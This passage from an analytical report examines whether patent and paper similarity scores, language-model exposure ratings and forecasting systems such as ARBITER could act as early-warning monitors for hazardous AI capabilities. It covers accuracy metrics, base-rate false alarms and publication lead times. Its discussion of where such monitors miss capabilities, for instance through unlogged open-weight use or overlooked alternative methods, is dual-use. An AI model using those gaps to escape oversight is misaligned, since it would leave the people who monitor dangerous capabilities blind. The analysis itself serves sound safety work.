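The problem is the middle part of the formula, which is 1 only if GPT-4, applying Eloundou and colleagues' rubric in 2023, rated the task as one a language model could speed up, alone or with extra software. If GPT-4 rated a task as unexposed, the formula gives a zero even if thousands of people now use Claude for it. A newer index that correctly rates the task as exposed would be penalized, while the 2023 score can never be penalized in this way because it determines which tasks can count.

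The effect on the results is large. The researchers set aside 3,391 tasks for testing, of which 257 had recorded use. They measured each index by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen task with recorded use above a randomly chosen task without it, counting ties as half. Random ranking would score 0.5 and a perfect index 1. The 2023 score had an AUC of 0.766, which looks respectable.

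However, 1,528 of the tasks without recorded use are ones that the 2023 score had itself excluded, so it was bound to rank them below every used task. The other 1,606 unused tasks are the real test. With nothing better than coin tosses on those, it would still have got:

$$\frac{1{,}528\times 1+1{,}606\times 0.5}{3{,}134}\approx 0.74$$

Its actual AUC among the tasks it rated feasible was 0.543, close to chance. The newer ratings reached 0.64 to 0.67 on the same tasks, which is a clear improvement, but they still put the wrong task first in about a third of pairs.

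Giving the models extra reading didn't improve their ratings. When they received news and research passages, facts about the workplace and instructions to break the task into parts, the average exposure score fell from 0.465 to 0.311. The AUC across all the test tasks also fell slightly, from 0.813 to 0.797. This doesn't directly test whether giving a language model relevant papers would improve its ratings of AI capabilities, because the passages were mostly about AI and work and the researchers changed all three kinds of help at once. Technical papers that report what a system did might be more useful.

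The study also shows that exposure scores depend heavily on how much credit they give for software that hasn't been built, a choice no data can settle. With no credit, 5.5 million US workers are in occupations with exposure above 0.5, based on the 2023 ratings. With half credit, the usual choice, the figure is 36.2 million, and with full credit it is 74.1 million. Anyone monitoring hazardous capabilities would face the same choice when scoring an attack step that AI could do only with tools nobody has written yet.

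Usage is an imperfect measure of what AI can do. People may not use Claude for a task because they prefer another product or their employer forbids it. They may also use it for a small part of a task without saving much time overall. Of 1,288 tasks with recorded use, the version of the new index fitted to Claude usage rated 304 as unexposed. Many of these involve some drafting or record-keeping in a job that is mostly other work.

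Usage records would be even less informative about dangerous tasks. Developers try to make their models refuse such requests, and someone planning an attack could run an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company would record the use. A low count could mean that AI can't do the task, that it refuses to, or that its use wasn't recorded.

### Where the measures agree

Recent ratings of exposure to language models agree with each other much better than the older scores that Frank, Ahn and Moro compared. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which uses 14 models to rate work described in Chinese job adverts, reports correlations of 0.73 to 0.77 with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings and 0.79 with the AI Occupational Exposure index, another widely used measure. These correlations do not necessarily show that researchers have settled on how to measure what AI can do.

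*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how well tasks suit reinforcement learning. Its scores for occupations have a correlation of about 0.91 with Eloundou and colleagues' scores, but the rating includes a first check that rules out many tasks. When the researchers kept only the tasks that passed, the correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.43, which suggests that much of the agreement came from the check.

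Correlations usually fall when researchers drop the extreme cases, so some decline was to be expected. The decline still shows that most of the agreement came from those cases. Almost any rater can see that a language model won't lay bricks but might help with a letter. It is harder to judge which of two desk tasks is more exposed, and the measures often differ on such comparisons.

The same contrast appears within *Who Counts as Exposed?*. The paper takes its classification of tasks as physical or non-physical from a study of Microsoft's Copilot. The simplest version of its new index, with equal weights and no extra reading, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.915. The same version separated used from unused tasks with an AUC of only 0.653 among tasks rated feasible under the 2023 score.

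This is a serious weakness for forecasting cyberattacks. Nearly every step of an attack takes place on a computer, so a score that mostly separates office work from manual work would rate them all as exposed. In biology, the score might at least separate writing a protocol from carrying it out in a laboratory, but people monitoring AI already know without text analysis that a chatbot can't do physical work.

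Text similarity and model ratings also agree only weakly on ordinary office tasks. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* found a correlation of 0.28 between them. The tenth of tasks most similar to real uses of Claude had ratings 44% higher, on average, than the least similar tenth. Similarity is therefore somewhat informative about how feasible the models rate tasks, but it would be a poor basis for a decision about any one task.

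The same study compared the models with 15 experts who build and test AI tools for the UK Civil Service. The experts rated 71 tasks using the same rubric. The models' average ratings predicted the experts' average ratings about as well as another panel of experts would, with a correlation of 0.89. Individual experts disagreed considerably, however, scoring 0.36 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

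Averaging many opinions removes individual quirks but not a mistake that everyone shares. If the experts and the models all misjudge how well AI can do a particular task in the same way, their averages will still agree. The error would be revealed only if an AI system attempted the task.

The choice of rater can matter as much as the task. The public-sector study mentions an experiment in which three leading models used Eloundou and colleagues' exact rubric, and their average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. The study's own researchers rescored a sample of tasks with older versions of two models, which gave ratings about 0.1 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference could accurately reflect progress in AI, but the older versions also ranked jobs differently. The correlation between old and new versions was 0.54 for one model and 0.36 for the other, compared with 0.68 between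 two current models from different companies.

A monitoring system that upgraded its rating model could raise new alarms even if no new research had been published. Its operators would need to rescore the old papers with the new model before they could treat a rise in scores as a sign that the research had changed.

### From an occupation to a dangerous project

Exposure scores look most reliable when researchers average them over many tasks. Among individual tasks scored as feasible, the 2023 score barely predicted Claude usage, but when researchers combined tasks into occupations, its correlation with usage was 0.64. In the public-sector study, the link between text similarity and model ratings rose from 0.28 for single tasks to 0.39 for whole job adverts.

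Two things probably make exposure scores more reliable for whole occupations than for single tasks. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel out in an average, and occupations differ in how much desk work they involve, which the scores detect well. Neither helps much with one step of an attack, because the monitor has only one score and no others to average it with.

Averages also hide most of the variation in exposure. In the Civil Service data, 65.3% of the variation was between tasks in the same role, while profession and grade together accounted for only 4.0%. If exposure varies as much between the steps of a dangerous project, a single score for the project would be a poor guide to exposure at the step most likely to stop the project.

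An average exposure score can also be misleading when AI can't do one of the necessary steps. If AI can do five of a project's six necessary steps, the exposure scores are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average is 0.83, higher than the score of the most exposed occupation in Septiandri and colleagues' ranking, but the project still fails if the people working on it can't do the sixth step either.

The same average could describe a very different project. Suppose AI has a five-in-six chance of succeeding at each step, and a failure at one step doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing all six in one attempt is:

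$$\left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^6\approx 0.33$$

If the attacker can try each step up to three times, the chance of getting past any one step rises to 1 − (1/6)³, or about 99.5%, and the chance of finishing rises to about 97%. In the first project, no number of attempts would help. An average of 0.83 is therefore compatible with certain failure and with near-certain success. (Real attempts may also use up scarce materials or alert the defenders, which would make retries less useful.)

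Exposure scores aren't probabilities of success, so a monitor can't simply multiply them in this way. The alternative suggested earlier, taking the lowest score among the steps that the actor can't already do, avoids that problem but creates others. One is that a step may have several possible methods. If an intruder can obtain a password by guessing it or by tricking an employee, AI needs to be capable of only one of them. A better rule would take the best score among the methods for each step, and then the worst score among the steps:

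$$\text{project score}=\min_{s}\ \max_{m\in M_s}\ \text{score}(m)$$

Here $M_s$ is the set of known methods for step $s$. If the only method on the list scores 0.2 and an analyst later adds one that scores 0.9, the score for that step rises to 0.9 without any change in AI. A project can therefore look blocked because the people who wrote the list didn't think of another method.

The lowest score is also more sensitive to mistakes than an average. Suppose AI can do all six steps, but the monitor has a 10% chance of wrongly scoring each one below the cut-off. If the errors are independent, all six steps will pass only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the time, so the monitor will miss the complete capability in nearly half of cases. Existing scores appear to be well below 90% accurate on individual desk tasks.

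## False alarms and missed capabilities

Webb's ranking placed elevator installers among the occupations most exposed to AI. Webb acknowledged the mistake and blamed it on the coarseness of word pairs. When Septiandri and colleagues scored the same occupation with embeddings of whole texts, only one of its 20 tasks passed their cut-off: using test equipment to find faults in motors, brakes and control systems. Tasks like welding rails to the shaft walls did not pass.

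### Wrong matches

Whole-text embeddings make mistakes of their own. One patent in the collection covers software that plans radiotherapy by learning from past patients' treatment plans. It was the closest patent to a radiation therapist's task of giving prescribed doses, which is a sensible match. But it was also the closest patent to the treatment plans that mental health and addiction counsellors write for their clients, and radiotherapy software is no help with those. Septiandri and colleagues present this patent's matches across sectors as an advantage of reading abstracts as well as titles.

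Here are four of the matches the paper lists. The last column is a plain reading of each pair, not a result from the paper.

| Task | Closest patent | Similarity | Relevant? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Enter new specifications into machine-tool programs | Recording changes to network equipment on a blockchain | 0.837 | No |
| Give prescribed doses of radiation | Planning radiotherapy | 0.833 | Yes |
| Develop treatment plans as a mental health counsellor | Planning radiotherapy | 0.808 | No |
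| Keep records of precision-farming information | Classifying soil and crop measurements | 0.790 | Yes |

No cut-off sorts these four matches correctly. One low enough to accept the farming match also accepts both wrong matches, and one high enough to reject the blockchain patent also rejects both correct matches. The blockchain match affected the results, because it was the strongest of the 11 matches that put machine-tool operators among the 20 most exposed occupations.

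A hazard monitor would be prone to similar errors. A paper on detecting intruders in a computer network covers most of the same subject matter as a description of how to break into one, so the two texts could easily get a high similarity score even if the paper would help only defenders.

Four examples can't show how often the method is wrong. To find that out, someone has to check a random sample of matches. Two of the researchers took 100 random pairs and independently judged whether the patent was relevant to the task. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, which measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

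$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which they gave the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "relevant". Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, both call 83 relevant and 13 irrelevant, and they disagree on the other four, with each calling two of them relevant. Then $p_o$ is 0.96. Each has called 85 pairs relevant, so $p_e$ is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.84.

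If they had given the opposite answers, with both calling 13 pairs relevant and 83 irrelevant, kappa would still be 0.84, but most of the matches would be wrong. The reported figure therefore shows that the two researchers largely agreed on which pairs were relevant, but it isn't an error rate. Their preprint and its supplement don't give the share of the 100 pairs they judged relevant.

Another of their checks compared whole abstracts with single sentences. It can't give an error rate either, because it started with 100 patents that the researchers had already confirmed were closely linked to a task, which excluded the wrong matches.

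### Occupations that the patents missed

The same measure also missed work that AI was about to affect. Using patents from 2010 to 2022, Septiandri and colleagues placed proofreaders, paralegals and telemarketers among the 20 least affected occupations. Language models now correct text, summarise legal documents and hold sales conversations. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, just before the period ended, so anyone who used this list as a warning would have overlooked these occupations.

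Septiandri and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't capture emerging technologies such as large language models, and they suggest repeating the analysis with later patents. Their main collection covers 2015 to 2022, and only 917 of its 24,758 patents (just under 4%) contain the keyword "natural language processing". They also used granted patents, many of which describe work done years earlier. As the Transformer paper illustrates, a model can also gain a skill from general training without any document that names the task.

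The measure could detect language work when a patent described it. Medical transcriptionists ranked 20th among the most affected occupations, and their closest patent covers using language processing to write clinical summaries. Proofreaders evidently had few patents that matched their work as closely.

The researchers published a ranking without dates, so it would be unfair to treat it as a failed forecast. A low rank means only that few of an occupation's tasks closely resembled an AI patent. But anyone using the same measure to monitor hazards would have to treat a low rank as reassurance, or at least as a reason to examine other capabilities first.

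Limiting the search to one country's patents also causes misses. Septiandri and colleagues added 153,854 English-language patents from China, Japan and South Korea, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the scores from US patents alone. But some occupations became newly exposed, mostly because of Chinese patents, including dredge operators, who had ranked second from the bottom using US patents alone. Scores can therefore correlate highly across hundreds of occupations despite a large error about one of them, which might be the one a monitor is looking for.

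### A cut-off that always flags a tenth of tasks

The AI Impact measure flags the top tenth of its 17,879 tasks, so it would flag about 1,788 even if it were based on AI patents from 1990 or on patents unrelated to AI.

The measure can therefore rank tasks, but it can't show that a capability has arrived. If a breakthrough raised every task's best match by the same amount, the same tasks would pass as before. With a fixed list of tasks, one can newly pass only if another stops passing.

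The rankings for different periods may show this. With patents from 2010 to 2020, software developers ranked eighth among the most affected occupations and computer programmers 12th. With patents from 2010 to 2022, neither was in the top 20. Adding patents can't make a task's best match worse, so if the researchers changed nothing else between the two rankings, these occupations fell because others overtook them, even though AI was getting better at programming during those years.

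Flagging a fixed share of tasks also limits how accurate the alarms can be. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 1,000 tasks, and AI becomes able to do 20 of the 1,000. Even if the monitor flags all 20, its other 80 flags are false alarms, so its precision is 20%. If AI instead becomes able to do 300 of the tasks, the monitor can catch at most 100 of them, so its recall can't exceed one third. The monitor would do best if it flagged the same share of tasks that AI becomes able to do, but nobody knows that share in advance.

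### How the choice of text model changes the result

With a fixed similarity threshold, the number of alarms could at least rise and fall with the evidence. But the right threshold depends on the model that turns the texts into numbers. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares seven such models on US patents. The oldest, TF-IDF, represents each document by its weighted word counts and doesn't account for synonyms. The other six produce embeddings. They include GTE, which works on any kind of text, and PaECTER, whose makers tuned it on patent citations.

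TF-IDF, GTE and PaECTER score similarity on different scales. For one pair of patent applications with no patent class in common, they give scores of 0.02, 0.49 and 0.89, respectively. For a pair that claimed the same invention, the scores are 0.28, 0.73 and 0.97. All three models score the matching pair higher, but a threshold of 0.80 would flag both pairs with PaECTER and neither pair with TF-IDF or GTE.

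The choice of model can also reverse a trend. Ganguli and colleagues used the text of legal claims in patents from 1836 to 2023 to measure the average similarity between patents issued in the same year. Similarity rises from 1850 to 1950 and then levels off when measured with TF-IDF, but falls for more than a century when measured with GTE. An economist who used only TF-IDF would conclude that inventors had been working on increasingly similar things, while GTE suggests the opposite.

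The operators of a hazard monitor could make the same mistake. If one text model showed new papers becoming more similar to a dangerous task each year, they might take that as a sign of AI progress, even if a different text model would show no rise in similarity.

To decide which model to trust, Ganguli and colleagues compared the models with human judgements in three ways. One test used patent interferences, disputes in which two or more inventors had independently applied for a US patent on the same invention. Specialist examiners identified these cases, so they show which applications experts consider nearly identical. PaECTER and GTE were best at identifying the competing applications, slightly ahead of a commercial OpenAI model and well ahead of TF-IDF.

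In another test, four research assistants looked at two pairs of old patents at a time and chose the pair whose patents were more alike. GTE agreed with them 82% of the time when they chose the first pair and 80% of the time when they chose the second. TF-IDF agreed with them less often, at 72% and 63%.

GTE's results differed from the assistants' judgments in about one case in five, even though these should have been easy cases. The researchers had selected cases in which GTE placed the two pairs at least 50 percentiles apart in similarity. Some of the mistakes may have been the assistants', because they weren't experts and read only short extracts.

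The third test measured whether the models rated patents as more similar when the patent office had put them in the same technical category. S-BERT did best on most versions of this test, and TF-IDF did worst on all of them. No model did best on all three tests, so the best choice depends on whether the user wants to find near-duplicates or broadly related work.

Ganguli and colleagues also found independent support for the falling trend. If inventors are spreading out, fewer of them should try to patent the same invention. The number of interferences, which are disputes between applicants claiming the same invention, fell from 2.71% of the number of patents issued in 1864–1901 to 0.05% in 1998–2014. Changes in how the patent office handled these disputes could have contributed to the decline.

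The best available model can change within months. In April 2024, *Mapping Inventions in the Space of Ideas, 1836–2022* (Ganguli, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, recommended S-BERT as the current standard. When S-BERT and TF-IDF gave different answers about which of two patents was closer to a third, people chose S-BERT's answer 71% of the time. By September, the researchers had tested more models and recommended GTE and PaECTER instead. Newer models aren't always better, though. TF-IDF, which dates from the 1970s, beat two neural network models in the interference test.

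The researchers asked two language models to judge the similarity of patents in place of people, but this didn't settle the choice either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers favoured GTE, and GPT-4's favoured S-BERT.

These tests don't give an accuracy figure for the AI Impact measure. Its text model, Sentence-T5, wasn't among the seven tested, and the tests compared patents with each other, while the measure compares a patent with a one-sentence description of a task. A monitor's operators would need to run similar tests on papers and dangerous tasks before choosing a model and a threshold.

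### Forecasting which terms would spread

The errors discussed so far concern whether two texts match, but a warning system must also predict what will happen later. IARPA's FUSE programme funded research for US intelligence agencies on whether software can do that. IARPA set out the programme's aims in *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)*. Experts were assessing new technologies one field at a time, often under severe time pressure and with few systematic checks against later events. IARPA wanted software that could read papers and patents in English and Chinese, nominate emerging technologies and give evidence for each nomination.

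The IARPA programme was based on the hypothesis that emerging technologies leave "discernible traces" in the published literature, and a hazard monitor would depend on the same assumption. IARPA's page lists Columbia University, Raytheon BBN and SRI International as the prime contractors but gives no results.

IARPA also funded the defence company BAE Systems to build ARBITER, a system with the same purpose. In *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues tested how well ARBITER could predict which technical terms would surge in patents three years later.

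ARBITER first extracts technical terms from the full text of patents by finding phrases that are common in one field but rare in general writing. It then measures each term with more than 200 indicators. Some count how many inventors or companies use the term each year, or how often it appears in the legal claims. Others are based on the surrounding words. For example, phrases like "we used" before a term suggest that the technology is mature enough to apply.

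Most of these indicators have a value for every year, so the researchers reduced each series to a single figure, such as its slope or its total over the latest three years. A statistical model called a Bayesian network then combined 30 to 50 indicators to estimate how much use of the term would grow. Finally, the researchers set a threshold above which ARBITER would predict a surge.

ARBITER, which forecasts which terms in patents will surge, has models for computer science, communications, biotechnology and semiconductors. For English patents, average recall was 0.49 and average precision was apparently 0.52. The source gives "average recall of 0.49 and 0.52", which seems to be missing the word "precision" before the second number. For Chinese patents, recall was 0.47 and precision was 0.61. ARBITER found about half of the terms that surged, and slightly more than half of its alarms were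 correct.

The paper doesn't report what share of the terms surged, so it's hard to judge ARBITER's precision. If half of all the English terms surged, flagging terms at random would give a precision of 0.50, almost the same as ARBITER's. If only 5% surged, ARBITER's alarms were about ten times as likely to be right as random ones. Babko-Malaya and colleagues suggest that precision was higher in Chinese because a larger share of the Chinese terms surged, which would make the task easier. The best indicators had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with later growth, so ARBITER probably did better than chance, but by an unknown margin.

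It's also unclear whether ARBITER could have done as well in real use. The researchers tuned it with cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting a model to some terms and their later outcomes, then testing it on other terms. A forecaster in 2007 wouldn't have known which terms would surge by 2010, and would have had to learn from earlier periods. The paper doesn't say whether the reported accuracy comes from a period later than the one used for tuning.

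ARBITER mostly detected growth that had already begun. The strongest indicators measured how much inventors were already using a term. After the researchers accounted for a term's earlier use, the best remaining indicator, the number of statements describing a technology as useful or in use, had a correlation of only 0.20 with later growth.

The indicators were also much better at predicting whether the use of a term would grow than how much it would grow. For example, a term's past frequency in abstracts had a correlation of 0.55 with whether its use grew. Among the terms that did grow, past frequency had a correlation of only 0.26 with the amount of growth. The indicators would therefore give little help to an analyst trying to separate a major development from a minor one.

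Babko-Malaya and colleagues give ten examples of forecasts from 2007 to 2010. "RFID antenna", a part used in electronic tags, scored highest at 0.60, about twice the score of "speech recognition". "Quantum computing" scored zero, which means ARBITER forecast that its use would stay level or fall. The researchers weren't surprised, because the term had rarely appeared in patents before 2007.

The zero may have been correct for those three years, but it would have been a poor guide to the field's importance. One of ARBITER's own indicators did suggest that the field was important. Of the ten terms, "quantum computing" was the one that most inventors used to describe their own invention. An early-warning system needs to detect a few inventors working on something new, and a model that relies on past growth will tend to miss them.

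ARBITER forecast the use of single terms in patents, rather than what technology could do. Mentions of speech recognition could double without any system becoming better at transcribing speech, or stay the same while systems improved enormously. If inventors adopted a new name for a technology, the old name could fade while the technology spread. These results show that software can partly predict trends in patent language, which is an easier problem than predicting a dangerous capability.

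### Why most alarms would be false

Dangerous capabilities are also likely to be much rarer than surging terms. Suppose a monitor reads 20,000 papers a year, and 10 of them point to a new hazardous capability. It finds half of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other papers. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them for a hazard monitor.

The monitor correctly flags five papers. It also flags 1% of the 19,990 irrelevant ones, which is about 200. Its precision is 5 / 205, or 2.4%, so reviewers would have to read 41 flagged papers to find each relevant one. If the false positive rate were 0.1%, there would be about 20 false alarms, and precision would rise to 20%.

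For a base rate $b$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the general formula is:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,b}{r\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

Here $b$ is 10 / 20,000, or 0.0005. At a false positive rate of 1%, even perfect recall would raise precision only to 4.8%, because the 10 correct alarms would come with 200 false ones. Cutting the false positive rate raises precision far more. With a recall of 50%, half of the alarms would be correct if the monitor flagged only one in every 4,000 irrelevant papers.

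The percentile cut-off would do much worse. If the monitor flagged the top tenth of papers, it would raise 2,000 alarms a year. Even if those alarms included all 10 relevant papers, its precision would be only 0.5%.

The interference test is a real example of the same problem. Ganguli and colleagues compared all 96,580 possible pairs of 440 patent applications. Only 322 pairs, about one in 300, were true interferences. They then set two thresholds for each model, a strict one that weights precision and recall equally and a lenient one that weights recall ten times as heavily as precision.

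| Model and threshold | True pairs found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GTE, lenient | 259 | 1,222 | 17% |
| TF-IDF, lenient | 253 | 5,306 | 5% |
| GTE, strict | 170 | 82 | 67% |
| TF-IDF, strict | 110 | 67 | 62% |

Both models rank true pairs above false ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99 for GTE and 0.98 for TF-IDF. But at the lenient threshold, 95% of TF-IDF's alarms and more than 80% of GTE's are false. A high AUC is therefore poor evidence that a monitor would raise useful alarms about rare events.

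The illustrative false positive rates also seem reasonable given these results. GTE wrongly flagged 1.3% of the irrelevant pairs at the lenient threshold and 0.09% at the strict one. With the same error rates, a monitor looking for 10 relevant papers among 20,000 would find about eight of them with 254 false alarms at the lenient threshold, or about five with 17 false alarms at the strict one. Even at the strict threshold, just under a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

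A hazard monitor would probably do worse than that. Two applications for the same invention are nearly identical, whereas an early paper may be only loosely connected to the danger it makes possible. The researchers also chose only applications that were in some interference, which made true pairs much more common than they would be among all patent applications. With ten times as many applications and true pairs, there would be about 100 times as many comparisons. At the same error rates, the precision of GTE's lenient threshold would fall from 17% to 2%.

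The number of comparisons matters for hazards as well, because a monitor would compare each paper with many dangerous steps. Suppose there are 50 steps, and each comparison has a 1% chance of producing a false match. If the errors are independent, the chance that an irrelevant paper matches at least one step is:

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 0.39$$

The monitor would then wrongly flag about 7,900 of the 20,000 papers. In practice the number would be lower, because the errors wouldn't be independent. A paper that resembles one step of a cyberattack is likely to resemble others. But adding more steps to catch more dangers would still produce more false alarms, unless the operators raised the threshold and accepted more misses.

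A monitor with a precision of 2.4% can still be useful. It reduces 20,000 papers to 205 and raises the share of relevant ones from one in 2,000 to one in 41. Experts could review that many papers, but nobody should act on an alarm before they have reviewed it.

The five relevant papers that the monitor missed are harder to deal with than the false alarms. Reviewers can count the false alarms, but the missed papers are among 19,795 unflagged papers that nobody has a reason to read. If reviewers checked a random 1,000 of those, they would have about a 77% chance of finding none of the five. They might then conclude that the monitor had missed nothing, even though it had missed half of the relevant papers.

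Even with a complete list of the relevant papers, one year would be too short to measure recall. If the list held 10 papers and the monitor found five, the 95% confidence interval for its true recall would run from about 19% to 81%. The operators would need many years of results, or a large set of past cases, to tell a good monitor from a poor one.

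## How far publications run ahead of capabilities

Even a correct warning can come too late. How early a monitor can warn depends on how soon researchers write about a capability and how long it then takes to arrive. Several studies have measured delays between research and everyday use, but most measure the time from one document to another, or from a working technology to its effects, so a long delay in these studies doesn't mean a monitor would have a long lead time.

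### From research to the labour market

No good general figure exists for the delay between getting a result and posting a preprint, because researchers rarely say when something first worked. AI developers sometimes do. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and published its technical report seven months later, in March 2023. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using the model. Journals are slower. The preprint on Evo 2, a genome model, appeared in February 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in March 2026, so anyone monitoring only journals would have learned of the model about a year later than someone reading preprints.

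Researchers often apply for a patent before they post a preprint. European law generally bars inventors from patenting something they have already made public, and US law gives them only a year after disclosure to file. Nguyen and Carraz (2023), in *A Novel Matching Algorithm for Academic Patent Paper Pairs*, looked for patents and papers that describe the same discovery at 17 Japanese universities and laboratories. Experts told them that universities generally advise researchers to apply for a patent first, though they can't strictly enforce this. William Shockley likewise made a discovery in his transistor work in January 1948, applied for a patent that June, and published the theory in 1949.

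Outsiders can't read an application when the inventor files it, however. The history of the Transformer shows how much difference that makes:

| Event | Date | Months after the preprint |
|---|---|---:|
| Google first applies for a patent | May 23, 2017 | −1 |
| Google's researchers post the preprint | June 12, 2017 | 0 |
| OpenAI releases its first GPT model | June 2018 | 12 |
| Google's researchers describe BERT, another language model | October 2018 | 16 |
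| The 18-month secrecy period ends | November 2018 | 17 |
| The US patent office grants the patent | October 2019 | 28 |
| Google announces that its search engine uses BERT | October 2019 | 28 |
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT | November 2022 | 65 |

Google applied for the patent before it posted the preprint, but anyone relying on patents could not have read about the design until 17 months after the preprint appeared. By then, two companies had built language models based on the design.

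The normal 18-month delay is shorter than it once was. *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) explains that US applications used to stay secret until the patent office granted them, which took about 3.5 years on average in 2000. A change in the law then cut the period of secrecy by about two years.

Some applicants for US patents can choose to keep their applications unpublished until the patent is granted. According to BlueIron IP's *MPEP § 1122*, an annotated copy of the US patent office's manual, they must certify that they haven't applied, and won't apply, in another country that publishes applications after 18 months. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) reports that the grant typically comes 24 to 30 months after filing, so a monitor sees these applications six to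 twelve months later than if they were published at 18 months. The US government can also order an inventor to keep an application secret if publication might harm national security, and it might do so for a hazardous capability.

The time from publication to product varies widely. Septiandri and colleagues found that papers on responsible AI, which covers subjects such as fairness and privacy, took about a year to reach a code repository, where other programmers can use them. Google also took about a year to put BERT into its search engine, but ChatGPT came out more than five years after the Transformer paper.

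The last delay, from product to a measurable effect on jobs, seems to be a year or two for language models, judging by the study of British government job adverts.

### How long patents take to cite a paper

Researchers often measure how science feeds into technology by looking at which papers patents cite. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017), in *The dual frontier*, did this for 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers, counting the citations needed to get from one to the other. A paper that a patent cites is one step away, and a paper cited by that paper is two steps away. They found that 80% of papers with any citations led forward to a patent, usually in two to four steps. Computer science was among the closest fields to patents and mathematics was the furthest away.

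That is encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor AI papers, but a step isn't a unit of time. Studies that count years give very different answers:

- In *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023), patents cited research on human-computer interaction that was 10.5 years old on average.
- Septiandri and colleagues report that papers on responsible AI take more than eight years to reach a patent.
- Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) gives the shortest figure, for research funded by the European Research Council.

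Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers counted. The 10.5-year figure was calculated from patents and all the papers they cite, including old classics. The 3.7-year figure covers projects funded from 2007 to 2016. Patent applications had cited 40% of those projects by the time of the report. The average can't yet include projects that will first be cited many years later, which would raise it.

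Septiandri and colleagues dealt with this problem by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that keeps track of the papers still waiting. It estimates the share of papers that no patent has cited by time $t$ after publication:

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of papers that get their first patent citation at time $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that were still uncited and under observation just before then. Suppose we follow ten papers. A patent cites one after two years and another after four, while two are so recent that we can follow them for only three years. The average lag among the cited papers is three years, but the estimated share of papers with no patent citation after four years is (1 − 1/10) × (1 − 1/7) ≈ 77%.

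The eight-year figure mainly shows that patents hadn't yet cited most of these papers when the data ended in 2022. Patents had cited only 97 of the 1,747. The papers date from 2015 to 2022, so the researchers couldn't have observed a lag of more than eight years.

The lag may also be growing. In human-computer interaction, the median age of papers cited in patents rose from about five years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 years in 2014. The newest paper cited in each patent also got older, from less than five years to around ten, which suggests that the rise wasn't only because there were more old papers to cite.

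A patent's citation of a paper doesn't show that the inventor used the research. *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles* (2026) makes this point about papers that cite patents, some of which mention the patent only as background. The same must be true of patents that cite papers. An inventor might have built the device without reading the paper, or read it years before applying for the patent.

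### Why decades of job data don't help with timing

Webb's tests on robots and software used changes in employment between 1980 and 2010, so a method can pass them without providing any information about lead time. Suppose robots reached welders in 1985 and packers in 2005, and employment in both occupations had fallen by 10% by 2010. Webb's regression would treat the two occupations alike, but a warning in 1984 would have given the welders one year to prepare and the packers 21.

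The averages are also too imprecise for a warning that has to be right to within a few months. In human-computer interaction, the lag averaged 10.5 years, with a standard deviation of 6.8 years. An official told that a capability would arrive in about ten years, give or take seven, would have no obvious date by which to have defences ready.

A more basic problem is that most of these delays are measured from too late a starting point. A robot already works when an employer buys it. The years that follow, in which other employers buy robots and jobs disappear, show how fast an existing ability spreads through an economy. A hazard monitor needs to know the time from the first informative paper to the first working robot, which Webb didn't measure. An attacker also doesn't need to wait for prices to fall or for an industry to retrain, and may need only one working copy.

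### Text that precedes an ability and text that reports it

A paper can give advance warning of a new ability only if it appears before any AI system has that ability. Many AI papers are written to announce that a system can now do something, though they can still give warning that the ability will spread.

Suppose a laboratory's system first does a dangerous task on January 1. The laboratory publishes a paper on March 1, and another group releases a free copy of the system on July 1. An alarm based on the paper would come two months after the ability arrives and four months before it spreads. Reporting only the four-month lead would make the alarm look much more useful to a developer than it is.

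Papers about attempts that failed or only partly succeeded are more promising, such as those introducing a benchmark that current models mostly fail. In August 2024, Zhang, Perry and colleagues published *Cybench*, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. The models they tested could solve tasks that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes, while the hardest task had taken a team almost 25 hours. The paper therefore described in detail work that AI couldn't yet do. By May 2026, models could do even the longest hacking tasks in AISI's separate collection.

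In a more recent example from biology, the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models as agents. Many scored around 80% when asked to name a tool for a particular function, such as designing a protein, but they did worse when the question described a realistic biological project.

The researchers then had the agents run two published tools, one that predicts which mutations help a virus evade immunity and one that designs proteins. The agents sometimes succeeded, but few did so every time, and they often failed because they mishandled data or had trouble working on their own. Closed models also refused many of the requests, so a low score didn't always mean a model lacked the ability.

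The RAND study documents an existing ability to choose a tool, but it predates the ability to run one reliably and identifies what is missing. A reader who knew about these failures could look for papers on agents that handle data better, though such papers might never mention biology.

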